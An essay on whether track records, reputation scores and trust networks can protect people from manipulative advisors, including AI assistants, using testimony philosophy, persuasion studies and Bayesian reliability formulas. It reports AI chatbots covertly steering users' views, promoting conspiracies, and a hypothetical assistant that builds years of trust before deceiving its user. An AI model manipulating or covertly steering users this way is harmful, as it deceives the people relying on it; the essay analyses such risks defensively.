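# Trust networks and track records as a defense against manipulative advisors

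## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to stop?

People have long used track records and trust networks to decide whom to believe. They rely on sources that have been right before, and on newcomers vouched for by someone they trust. These methods may have a new use now that AI systems can argue better than most people and advise nearly anyone. A person could listen only to sources that have earned trust, directly or through others, which would keep manipulators, human or AI, from being heard at all.

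Suppose a retired teacher, Ruth, lives by such a rule. Her list has seven names: her sister, two old colleagues, her doctor, her accountant, one newspaper and one AI assistant that she has used for three years. Software on her phone and laptop blocks everything else. Calls from unknown numbers do not ring, advertisements do not load, and messages from strangers go to a folder she never opens. When she has to decide about a hip operation, a pension transfer or a vote, she hears no arguments from anyone outside the list, whether they are fraudulent or the best advice she could have had.

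Each of the seven is an advisor, meaning any person, organization or AI system whose statements someone uses to form beliefs or make decisions. The definition includes decisions because advice can change what people do without much changing what they believe about the world. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly chose some of them to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how much people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it hardly changed their uncertainty about inflation or their understanding of economic concepts.

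Manipulation is changing someone's beliefs or choices by methods they would reject if they understood them. Persuasion is the wider term and includes honest argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws nearly the same line, saying that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and turn down, while manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. The first definition is a little broader because it also covers an advisor who tells Ruth nothing false but always raises the pension transfer late at night, when she is tired and inclined to agree. Both definitions are awkward for the person being manipulated to apply, since someone who already understood the methods would mostly be safe from them.

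A source filter is a rule that admits or weighs information by who sent it. Ruth's filter is strict and blocks some senders, while a milder one would let everybody through and give some senders more weight. The main alternative is message screening, which judges a message by its content and likely effect on the reader, whoever sent it.

Track records, reputation systems and trust networks are ways to fill the filter's list. A track record is the history of a source's checkable statements and how they turned out. Ruth's accountant has correctly predicted her tax bill five years running, which counts toward the record, but the accountant's opinion that a pension transfer will look wise in twenty years adds nothing until then. If Ruth has no history with someone, she can rely on other people's experience. A reputation system, such as the star ratings on a shopping site, turns reports of past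 behavior into a score that strangers can use. A trust network is a graph in which people or machines vouch for one another, and it helps someone decide how far to trust a person they do not know directly. If Ruth's doctor vouches for a surgeon and the surgeon vouches for a physiotherapist, a path of trust runs from Ruth to the physiotherapist, whom she has never met.

### Where the idea appears in writing on AI

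The proposal appears as an aside in the AI safety literature. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, considers AI models that predict what cameras will show. Some plans produce reassuring footage only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model may contain the information that something is wrong, and the report looks for a way to extract it. As in Ruth's case, someone has to act on the output of a system that has better information than they do.

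In a comment under the report, Paul Christiano, the first of its three authors, listed three things a person might do about manipulation. He was replying to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years. He was addressing the problem that people can have preferences about which arguments they hear and still be unable to decide, or even define, whether a friend is helping or manipulating them. Christiano wrote that such people could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge who is safe, perhaps in light of others' histories. They could also deal only with people they trust, or make commitments early on, such as not to use powerful AI advisors.

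Christiano's comment mentions each of these only briefly. He did not present any of them as a solution, and he adds that nothing in the report will help with them. Still, all three are filters of a kind. Dealing only with trusted people is the simplest source filter. Reflecting apart postpones the filter, because whoever comes out of seclusion must then judge others by their track records. Giving up AI advisors filters by type of source, and it has held up the least well of the three. Christiano remarked even then that the time for such commitments was quickly approaching and passing, and powerful AI advisors are now in everyday use. Ruth could still take the assistant off her list, but she could not stop her doctor, her accountant and her newspaper from consulting one.

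### How strong is the threat?

The best evidence that AI systems can out-argue people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

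The AI systems were compared with strong human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Nineteen professional canvassers, with a median of roughly 10,000 career conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

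The advantage also held for donations, at least small ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Volume seems to explain most of the gap between the AI systems and the debaters. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. An AI persuader's advantage therefore depends partly on how much it gets to say to someone, which a source filter can restrict.

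The audience didn't do much screening either. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the persuaders' claims through an automated fact-check and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. This is probably the best argument for judging claims by their source, because it suggests that an ordinary reader in an ordinary conversation cannot spot false claims by judging their content.

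A pleasant and instructive conversation is a bad reason to put an advisor on the list. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The model could shift beliefs substantially in both directions. People it steered toward the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and came away with more trust in AI. Later corrections undid the shift toward the conspiracy, and instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened the effect. If Ruth admitted her assistant because it seemed to know a great deal, she may have let in the kind of advisor her filter was meant to keep out.

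All of this evidence concerns persuasion, much of which may have been honest. The experiments with debaters and canvassers measure an ability that a manipulator could use, but not how often anyone uses it to manipulate, or how well it works on people who have not agreed to sit through an argument.

A field experiment from November 2026 is much less alarming on that last point. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third group did too, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds. The covert arguments shifted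 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, which comes to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively on a two-way policy question.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar view from the wider evidence. In that account, AIs beat the best human persuaders in studies, but there is no sign of comparable effects outside them. Tadepalli's explanation, given in the subtitle, is that an AI can out-debate people but cannot make them listen. If that is right, a source filter intervenes at the right point, because it governs whom people listen to. A patient attacker would then also have good reason to become one of the sources people listen to.

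### What about an advisor trusted for years?

Neither experiment tested an established relationship. The persuaders in the work of Hackenburg and colleagues were strangers to their audience, and the researchers caution that AI's lead may not extend to competing with people the audience already knows and trusts. This is mildly encouraging for Ruth, because her sister may be able to compete with a clever chatbot, but it is less encouraging if Ruth's three-year relationship is with the chatbot.

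Persuasion also fades. When the researchers followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell from zero. But those participants had only one or a few conversations, while an advisor in daily use can repeat itself.

The covert chatbot comes closer to Ruth's assistant, because people used it for weeks in conversations of their own. As a rough estimate, if the covert effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would equal the effect of one open conversation after a little over a year and a half on the attitude scale, or a little over three years on the two-way question. Eight weeks is too short to show whether the effect would add up, level off or wear away, so these figures are only a reason not to assume that an effect that is small after two months would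 still be small after ten years.

There is a further gap, and I think it is the larger one for practical purposes.

The covert chatbot argued against views people already held, on a political question where they had some practice resisting persuasion. Ruth, however, mostly asks her assistant about things like surgeons and pension funds, where she has no settled opinion and wants to be told what to do. The spending experiment by Gorodnichenko and Heil suggests that advice can influence such decisions, since five minutes of it changed how people acted on their expectations. A manipulative advisor could harm Ruth with one bad recommendation on the day of the pension transfer, without having to shift her politics by a point a month.

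### Four attackers

How well the filter works depends on who is trying to get past it. The four cases below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

One kind of attacker is a stranger who has no standing with Ruth but tries to reach her anyway. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes an everyday example, in which American political campaigns are experimenting with AI that texts with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them. Ruth's software blocks all such strangers, including honest ones, however good their arguments are. Isolated communities are the extreme case of the harm this can do.

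A stranger can forge his references. A financial adviser, for example, might have four hundred glowing reviews all written by the same program, or a dozen professional contacts who do not exist. A list of trusted sources that never changes is immune to this. But doctors retire and newspapers close, so Ruth will sooner or later need new names, and to find them she depends on what others report. Software that can hold thousands of conversations at once can also fake that many customer recommendations.

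A trusted source who has been manipulated is a different problem, because nobody on the list has turned against Ruth. Her sister spends an evening with a persuasive chatbot, comes away convinced, and passes the conclusion on in good faith. The filter lets the message in because it comes from her sister. This is not unlikely. Among participants who initially opposed the position they were to discuss, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. But people may be slower to pass on what a chatbot has talked them into than to believe it. When Costello and colleagues asked their participants to write mock social media posts, arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on what people wrote, while arguments against it had a large effect.

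The last attacker is a trusted source that was hostile from the start. Ruth's assistant may have served someone else since she installed it. Its maker may earn a commission on a certain pension product, or the assistant may pursue some aim that its maker never intended. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) warns of the common version, in which people who ask language models for practical and personal advice become vulnerable to subtle steering toward hidden incentives that conflict with their own interests. Such an assistant has every reason to give good advice for three years, because that keeps it on the list. Until it recommends the wrong pension, its track record can look exactly like an honest assistant's, and by then Ruth may have vouched for it to her sister.

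## When is it reasonable to take someone's word?

Ruth believes she needs a hip replacement because her doctor told her so. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything people tell one another as true, in or out of court, and have argued since the eighteenth century about when a listener may believe it. Some hold that Ruth needs evidence that her doctor is reliable, others that she may believe the doctor unless she has a reason not to. Anyone setting up a source filter must take a side, because the filter will either admit or block a sender with no history.

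### Evidence first or trust first

David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) is the classic argument that we need evidence before we take someone's word. Hume thought our only reason to believe what people say is our experience that it is usually true. We have found that people mostly remember well enough, tend to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying.

Hume weighs evidence of any kind by comparing the number of cases on each side. A hundred cases against fifty support only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one support a fairly strong expectation. He applies this rule to witnesses, and says we should trust them less when they contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain from what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully. He also distrusts eloquence, because he thinks that at its height it leaves little room for reason. He thought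 any traveling preacher could have this effect on a crowd, though great orators seldom had it on an educated audience.

*David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* argues that, for Hume, seeing testimony turn out true or false teaches us about human nature, and this knowledge justifies believing people. On this reading, a listener doesn't need to keep a tally for each speaker. Ruth can believe a stranger who tells her the time because she knows what people are like. She doesn't know AI assistants this well, and they may have nothing like shame to keep them honest.

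Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, answered Hume in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He held that people are born disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If trust came from experience, Reid argued, it would be weakest in small children and grow with evidence. But small children believe nearly everything and learn only later whom to doubt. This is a good argument about where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that our natural trust is reliable.

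The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady made the more damaging argument, first in a 1973 article and then in his book *Testimony* (1992). Hume says that trust rests on "our" observation that reports match the facts, and Coady asks whose observation that is. If it is humanity's, Ruth knows about it only because other people have told her, so Hume's argument is circular. If it is her own, she has observed far too little. She has checked that her sister was at the station when she said she would be, and thousands of other small things, but never the date of her own birth, the circulation of the blood or most of the world's geography. Everyone else has also personally checked only a small fraction of what they believe.

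One answer in Hume's defense comes from Alvin Goldman (2001), who tentatively suggests in *Experts* that even small children may have decent evidence for taking people's word. Most of what they first hear is about objects in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and they can see that the speaker sees the objects too. That could teach a child that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know.

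Coady's second argument is about language. Suppose explorers met a people whose reports never matched the facts. The explorers could not work out what the words meant, since learning the word for rain depends on hearing it mostly when it rains, and so they could not identify the sounds as reports. If so, there can be no testimony without some general truthfulness. In *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, Shogenji defends the demand for evidence against both arguments. The second matters less to Ruth than it may seem to, because she is worried about one advisor, who could lie all the time even if a whole community could not.

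### Watching the speaker

In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) makes that last point and builds a middle position around it. She agrees with Coady that children begin by simply trusting and that nobody can justify everything they have learned from others all at once, but she denies that anyone needs to. Ruth needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, and she can draw those grounds from everything else she knows, including what other people have taught her.

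Fricker considers a speaker trustworthy on a matter if he is sincere, meaning that he believes what he says, and competent, meaning that if he sincerely said it, it would be so. A listener may presume sincerity, but only while staying alert for signs of deceit. She may presume competence on everyday matters, such as the speaker's name, what he had for breakfast or what is on the table in front of him. On anything harder, she needs to know something about his abilities and circumstances. Most of this monitoring is unconscious, and a listener who can only say that the speaker seemed perfectly normal has still monitored him. Fricker adds that people rightly check more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

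As Fricker openly states, the presumption of sincerity assumes that skilled deceivers are rare and that other liars usually give themselves away. The second assumption looks weak, because in experiments people who judge from a speaker's manner whether he is lying generally do little better than chance. Fricker's defenders can reply that people in ordinary life rely less on manner than on what they know about the speaker and his motives. Text from a stranger provides neither kind of evidence, and participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at spotting false claims in such text.

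Fricker's presumptions hold only in communities where nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere. Without that condition, she writes, language might still thrive, but it would be much harder to learn anything from what people said. The condition could fail in an inbox full of automated persuaders even if it holds in face-to-face conversation.

She also thinks that understanding why someone says something is a better way to judge them than their track record, and that it should win when the two conflict. A footnote mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the farmer because he has fed it every day, until he wrings its neck. The chicken would have done better to ask why the farmer was feeding it. Ruth can ask why an assistant has given her three years of good advice, but the answer may be much harder to find.

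In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues turned from what listeners should do to what they actually do, and argued that people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation. They reasoned that communication could not have lasted unless listeners gained from it on average, and that listeners who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. Some of these abilities assess whether the source is competent and well disposed toward the listener. Others check whether a claim fits with what the listener already believes. Even preschool children prefer to learn from someone who has named familiar objects correctly.

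Sperber and colleagues argue that vigilance makes trust possible. They compare this to a busy street, where pedestrians can rely on one another not to collide because each pays some attention to the others. Their account may also explain how Reid's description of trusting children and Fricker's description of monitoring adults can both be accurate, since low-level vigilance looks like plain trust until something triggers it. But people acquired their habits of vigilance among other people. These habits may not work on software that is fluent, patient and agreeable with everyone, and the evidence so far is not encouraging.

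### Experts believe other experts

Even scientists cannot check everything personally, as John Hardwig (1985) explains in *Epistemic Dependence*. He describes a physics article with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produced a certain kind of short-lived particle. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build and improve, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events. A physicist doing all this alone would finish long after the result was obsolete, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own article.

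Hardwig argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who insisted on thinking everything through independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that her doctor has good reason to believe it. She can check on the doctor by asking other doctors, but that only lengthens the chain of people she relies on.

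Hardwig thinks that Ruth's reasons are evidence only that her doctor knows about hips, not evidence about her own hip. Ben Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects this claim. Almassi seems right for practical purposes. If doctors who recommend the operation are usually correct, the recommendation is evidence that Ruth needs it, just as a ringing smoke alarm is evidence of a fire.

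Hardwig remarks in passing that a layperson often has good reason to ask whether an expert is biased or lying, even though attacking the person rather than the argument is usually poor form. This is close to an argument for source filters. Laypeople mostly have to accept or reject an expert's argument without testing it, so the speaker's motives matter a great deal to them, and less to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. As AI systems come to make arguments that few people can check, more people will be in the layperson's position on more subjects.

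Hardwig also reassures laypeople that if they pick a lesser expert by mistake, that expert's opinion will still be better than their own. This is true of honest experts, but a hostile expert who knows far more than Ruth may still leave her worse off than if she had guessed.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman's paper is about how Hardwig's layperson can choose between experts who disagree. One surgeon recommends the operation, another advises against it, and Ruth cannot train as a surgeon before she decides. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use, some of which would stand up to a manipulator much better than others.

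A novice choosing between two surgeons can listen to them argue. Much of what they say will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't judge whether it is true. But if one surgeon answers every objection and the other answers none, she may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching. A fast, fluent AI system would do very well on this test whether or not it was right.

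Someone choosing between two surgeons can count how many other experts agree with each, although agreement adds nothing when the others merely repeat what one of them said. She can also check how other experts rate the two, including their degrees and licenses, and ask what each surgeon stands to gain. Goldman cites research by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such interests are useful evidence because novices can often find out about them, but hidden interests and biases shared by a whole profession are much harder to see from outside.

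The fifth kind is the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. But if Ruth cannot judge claims about surgery, how can she tell which surgeon has been right in the past?

Goldman's answer is that a claim novices cannot check at one time may be easy for them to check at another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer has some special knowledge or method, without understanding what it is. Similarly, Ruth may have no idea why her boiler has stopped, but she can tell whether it runs after the plumber's visit.

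Checking an advisor's track record is most informative when luck is unlikely to explain their successes. A doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, so one who regularly prescribes something that works is probably not guessing. Goldman adds that checking a few experts can support trust in many more, because the proven ones train others and can say who else is good.

Goldman's conclusion is still mixed. Jurors, for example, usually cannot look up the records of the rival experts who testify. Some later philosophers are more pessimistic and argue that using Goldman's criteria well takes the expertise that novices lack. Ruth would need to know a fair amount about medicine to tell a demanding qualification from a worthless one. Judging a track record takes less expertise than judging credentials, but it only works for claims that can be checked in time, and the eclipse will probably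 come too late for anyone who read Goldman's paper when it appeared.

In Fricker's terms, the astronomer's correct predictions are also good evidence of competence, but they show sincerity only on those occasions. Ruth needs a further assumption to conclude that the astronomer's next statement will be sincere too. That assumption is fairly safe when she is choosing between honest rivals, but she can't rely on it when an advisor may be manipulating her, because she is trying to find out whether that advisor is sincere.

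### Can a machine give its word?

All these philosophers had human speakers in mind, and an AI assistant's answers may not count as testimony. The case against starts from Richard Moran's argument in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a person who tells someone something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth, which is part of what gives the listener a reason to believe it. If Ruth's accountant is wrong about her tax bill, Ruth can hold the accountant responsible. She can't do the same with an AI assistant, which can produce the words of an apology but has no license to lose and cannot pay the fine.

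Fricker's definition of testimony supports the same conclusion. It excludes cases where a listener learns which of a group of creatures' sounds go with which facts, but doesn't regard the creatures as agents who are saying something. Such a listener treats them as a barometer. If the assistant is a kind of barometer too, Ruth owes it no presumption of honesty and should rely on it exactly as far as its answers have matched the facts, which is roughly Hume's standard.

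In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed an intermediate category, quasi-testimony, for machine output that people receive much as they receive testimony. They noted that machines, unlike human speakers, kept to a script and could not easily change context, but current chatbots have largely erased those differences. They also held that a human speaker has moral worth and a machine does not, which is still debated. Philip Nickel had suggested in 2013 that law or convention could make someone else responsible for a machine's statements, so that the machine speaks as a proxy. Ruth would then be trusting the company behind the assistant, and the company would belong on her list.

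Ruth should hold an AI assistant to the standard of proof she would apply to a barometer, and also question its motives as she would a salesman's. Neither view alone requires both. The barometer view requires evidence and takes nothing on faith, but barometers have no aims and nobody gains by tampering with them. An AI assistant may be working for someone else, and for a filter that possibility matters more than whether the word "testimony" applies.

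### The first names on the list

Default trust works well when most messages are honest, but cheap automated messaging can quickly change that. Suppose 100 strangers each contact Ruth once, and 95 of them are honest. If she believes them all, one in twenty deceives her. Now suppose the five dishonest strangers use software to contact her a hundred times each. She gets 595 messages, 500 of them dishonest, even though the proportion of honest people hasn't changed. Reid and Coady both allow that reasons for doubt can override trust, and this would be a very good reason to doubt any stranger's message. Their principle would still hold, but it would hardly ever justify Ruth in believing one of these messages.

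Demanding proof has the opposite problem, because it can leave a person with nobody to trust. If Ruth's grandson accepts only sources with a proven record and moves to a country where he knows nobody, he can't rely on his neighbors to recommend a doctor, because they have no record with him either. Hardwig concedes that people can't rationally defer to experts if they have no way of finding out who the experts are. Ruth avoided this only because she never applied such a rule to her first sources. She trusted her sister long before she could have checked anything her sister said, and much of her later list came through people she had trusted without checking.

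The grandson could start with small claims that he can check within days, such as a neighbor's advice about the buses or a plumber's promise that the boiler will keep working. But he has to hear such claims before he can check them, and software like Ruth's would block them all. If he lets unproven sources through to test them, some may be very good at persuading him before the results come in.

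## How much does a track record reveal?

Ruth's grandson, who tests his new neighbors with questions about buses and boilers, has to decide how many correct answers are enough. This is easiest to calculate for sources that make honest mistakes, so it helps to start with them and leave aside advisors who tell the truth now in order to deceive later. Even an honest source's record can be a poor guide when the next question matters far more than the earlier ones or is about a different subject.

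### Counting right and wrong statements

A simple percentage would make a plumber who has been right once look perfect. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online marketplaces that avoids this. If a source has been right r times and wrong s times, its expected reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A source with no record scores 1/2, and one correct statement raises that to 2/3. A source with seven correct statements and one wrong one scores 0.8, and a source with 98 correct out of 100 scores 99/102, or about 0.97.

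The formula comes from treating the source's reliability as an unknown number p between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The probability that a source with reliability p makes r right and s wrong statements is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the same expression gives the relative plausibility of each value of p after those statements have been checked. Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution. Its average is the integral of p^(r+1) × (1 − p)^s divided by the integral of p^r × (1 − p)^s, both from 0 to 1. Since the integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, this ratio simplifies to the score above. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary right statement and one imaginary wrong statement to every record.

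A single score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A source with seven right and one wrong scores 0.8, and so does a source with 79 right and 19 wrong, but the second estimate is much more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12.

Because sources change, Jøsang and Ismail let old results fade. Each time a new result comes in, the system multiplies the existing counts by a forgetting factor, such as 0.9. With that factor, the count of right statements can never exceed 10, so a source that is always right can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. A factor of 0.99 raises the maximum score to 0.99, but then the score takes much longer to fall after a source goes bad.

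### One very large decision

Surgeons have a similar problem when an operation has never yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them that after n operations without a disaster, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. This rule of three works for n above about 30. It also applies to a source that has made n correct statements in a row. A source with error rate e does this with probability (1 − e)^n, and setting that to 5% gives an e of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

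An advisor who has made 300 checked statements without an error could still have an error rate of about 1%. With a shorter record, the rate could be much higher. Ruth's accountant has predicted five tax bills correctly, but by the exact calculation, the accountant's error rate could be as high as 45%.

An error rate of 1% may be fine for restaurant recommendations. Suppose Ruth's assistant has given her 300 pieces of advice, all correct and each with about $50 at stake. She now asks it where to invest a pension of $400,000. If the true error rate is 1% and a mistake would lose the full amount, her average expected loss rises from 50 cents per piece of advice to $4,000. To bring it back to 50 cents, she would need an error rate of one in 800,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 2.4 million checked statements without a mistake.

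Nobody has a record like that with any advisor, so Ruth needs other protection for the largest decisions. She could ask someone who doesn't rely on the same assistant, or move a small part of the money first. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, which would stop a seller from building a reputation on trivial sales. But this doesn't help if the advisor has never handled a large decision.

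The 1% is also a worst case, about three times the expected error rate of 1 in 302 that the beta score gives for the same 300 statements. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be safe may backfire when making a decision, and recommends starting from everything one already knows. If Ruth compared worst cases, she would prefer the assistant (1%) to her accountant (45%) even on tax, only because she has asked the assistant more questions.

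She knows more than that about accountants, who have to pass exams and can lose their licenses. If she treats this knowledge as equal to having seen 19 right statements and one wrong one, five correct tax bills bring the accountant's score to 24/25, or 0.96, compared with 0.86 under the basic formula. She has less to go on when deciding what to assume about an AI model that came out last month.

### Judging the claim and the source together

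Both calculations require someone to check whether the statements were true. Often Ruth can only compare them with her own opinion. If a stranger tells her that the earth is flat, she will think less of the stranger without checking anything, and she will usually be right to.

Philosophers have tried to work out how a hearer should revise beliefs about a claim and its source at the same time. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare the two best-known models, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and by Erik Olsson (2011). In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth and might as well come from coin flips. Call the hearer's initial belief in the claim h and her initial trust in the source t. The chance that the source is reliable and affirms the claim is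 ht, because a reliable source affirms only what is true. The chance that it is a randomizer and affirms the claim is (1 − t)/2. Once the source has affirmed the claim, Bayes' rule gives

new trust = ht / [ht + (1 − t)/2]

new belief = h[t + (1 − t)/2] / [ht + (1 − t)/2]

Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that people have to stay in bed for a week after a hip replacement. She gives only a 10% chance to the truth, which is that most patients walk within a day or so. A new physiotherapist, whom she trusts at 0.8, tells her the truth. Here ht is 0.08 and (1 − t)/2 is 0.10, so her trust falls to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, even though her belief in the claim rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the physiotherapist had repeated the falsehood that Ruth already believed, her trust would have risen to 0.88.

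The problem gets worse if Ruth is wrong about several things. The table shows how her trust changes as the physiotherapist makes three true statements on separate points, each of which she thinks is only 10% likely to be true. The last column shows what would happen if she could check each statement.

| True statements so far | Trust if Ruth can't check | Trust if Ruth checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
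| 1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

By the third statement, Ruth trusts the source so little that her belief in the statement rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. She has followed Bayes' rule at every step, and her only mistake was in what she believed at the start. If she trusts her doctor at 0.99 and hears the first true statement from the doctor instead, her trust falls only to 0.95 and her belief in the claim rises to 0.96. A source with a long, checked record can therefore convince Ruth of unwelcome truths, while she may soon drop an accurate newcomer who contradicts her.

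Olsson's model allows for every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, so a hearer can come to treat a source's statements as evidence for the opposite. Suppose her average estimate of the source's reliability starts at 0.67, as in Merdes and colleagues' simulations, and she hears the same true statements. Her estimate falls to 0.55 after the first and 0.45 after the second. Because an estimate below 0.5 means she expects the source to be wrong more often than right, the third true statement makes her slightly more confident that it is false.

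People seem to reason somewhat like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then showed them a claim from that source and asked again. In one example, some participants saw a nurse and others a drug addict, who recommended either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the reliability ratings by about 0.5 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.1. When the study was repeated with 79 people, expected claims raised the ratings again, but the drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also believed a claim less after an unreliable source made it. This fits Olsson's model, in which a claim from a sufficiently unreliable source is evidence for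 the opposite.

Merdes and colleagues simulated hearers who began undecided about a claim and received ten reports on it from one source, whose real accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. Hearers who kept revising their trust in the source ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of a hearer whose trust stayed fixed at about two thirds. A mildly trusting hearer also failed to discover that a source was always wrong, because ten consistent false reports look just like ten consistent true ones. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) had already found much the same for Olsson's model.

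Knowing in advance how often claims of that kind are true helped only in some cases. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem of judging a source whose past statements nobody has checked. If Ruth wants her list to improve, she should promote and remove sources based on what she has been able to check, and be suspicious of her feeling that someone talks sense.

### Reliability on another subject

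The scores assume that Ruth's next question is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Suppose her accountant has made 90 checkable statements about tax, all correct, and 10 about investments, 8 of them correct. The combined score is the 0.97 from earlier, but the separate scores are 0.99 for tax and 0.75 for investments. A pension transfer is mostly an investment question, so Ruth has only ten statements to go on, and the other ninety make her overconfident.

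But if she divides the record too finely, some parts will be empty. The accountant may never have advised her on a pension transfer, and a score of 1/2 on that subject would ignore everything else she knows. How far reliability carries over depends on why the source was right. Care with figures would also help with pensions, whereas a good memory for tax rules would not.

People can roughly guess from what someone does well what else that person can do. A surgeon who understands hips can probably read a blood test. The same guesses may fail with AI systems, which can be good at hard things and bad at easy ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recalls language models that could not count the letter r in "strawberry" and did not grasp that probabilities add up to 100%. Newer models have overcome both problems, but a user who had seen an older one write a good essay would hardly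 have expected it to miscount letters.

### Questions nobody checks

Ruth can find out whether her assistant was right about a train, but she has no comparable way to check whether it summarized a political debate fairly. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how a record built on the first kind of question could carry over to the second. She imagines an assistant that generally sounds wise and gives people correct, useful information about daily life, where they know the right answer, so they come to expect better advice from it than from their friends on questions where they don't. They let it summarize the news and decide much of what they see, and eventually they find it hard to switch to another product.

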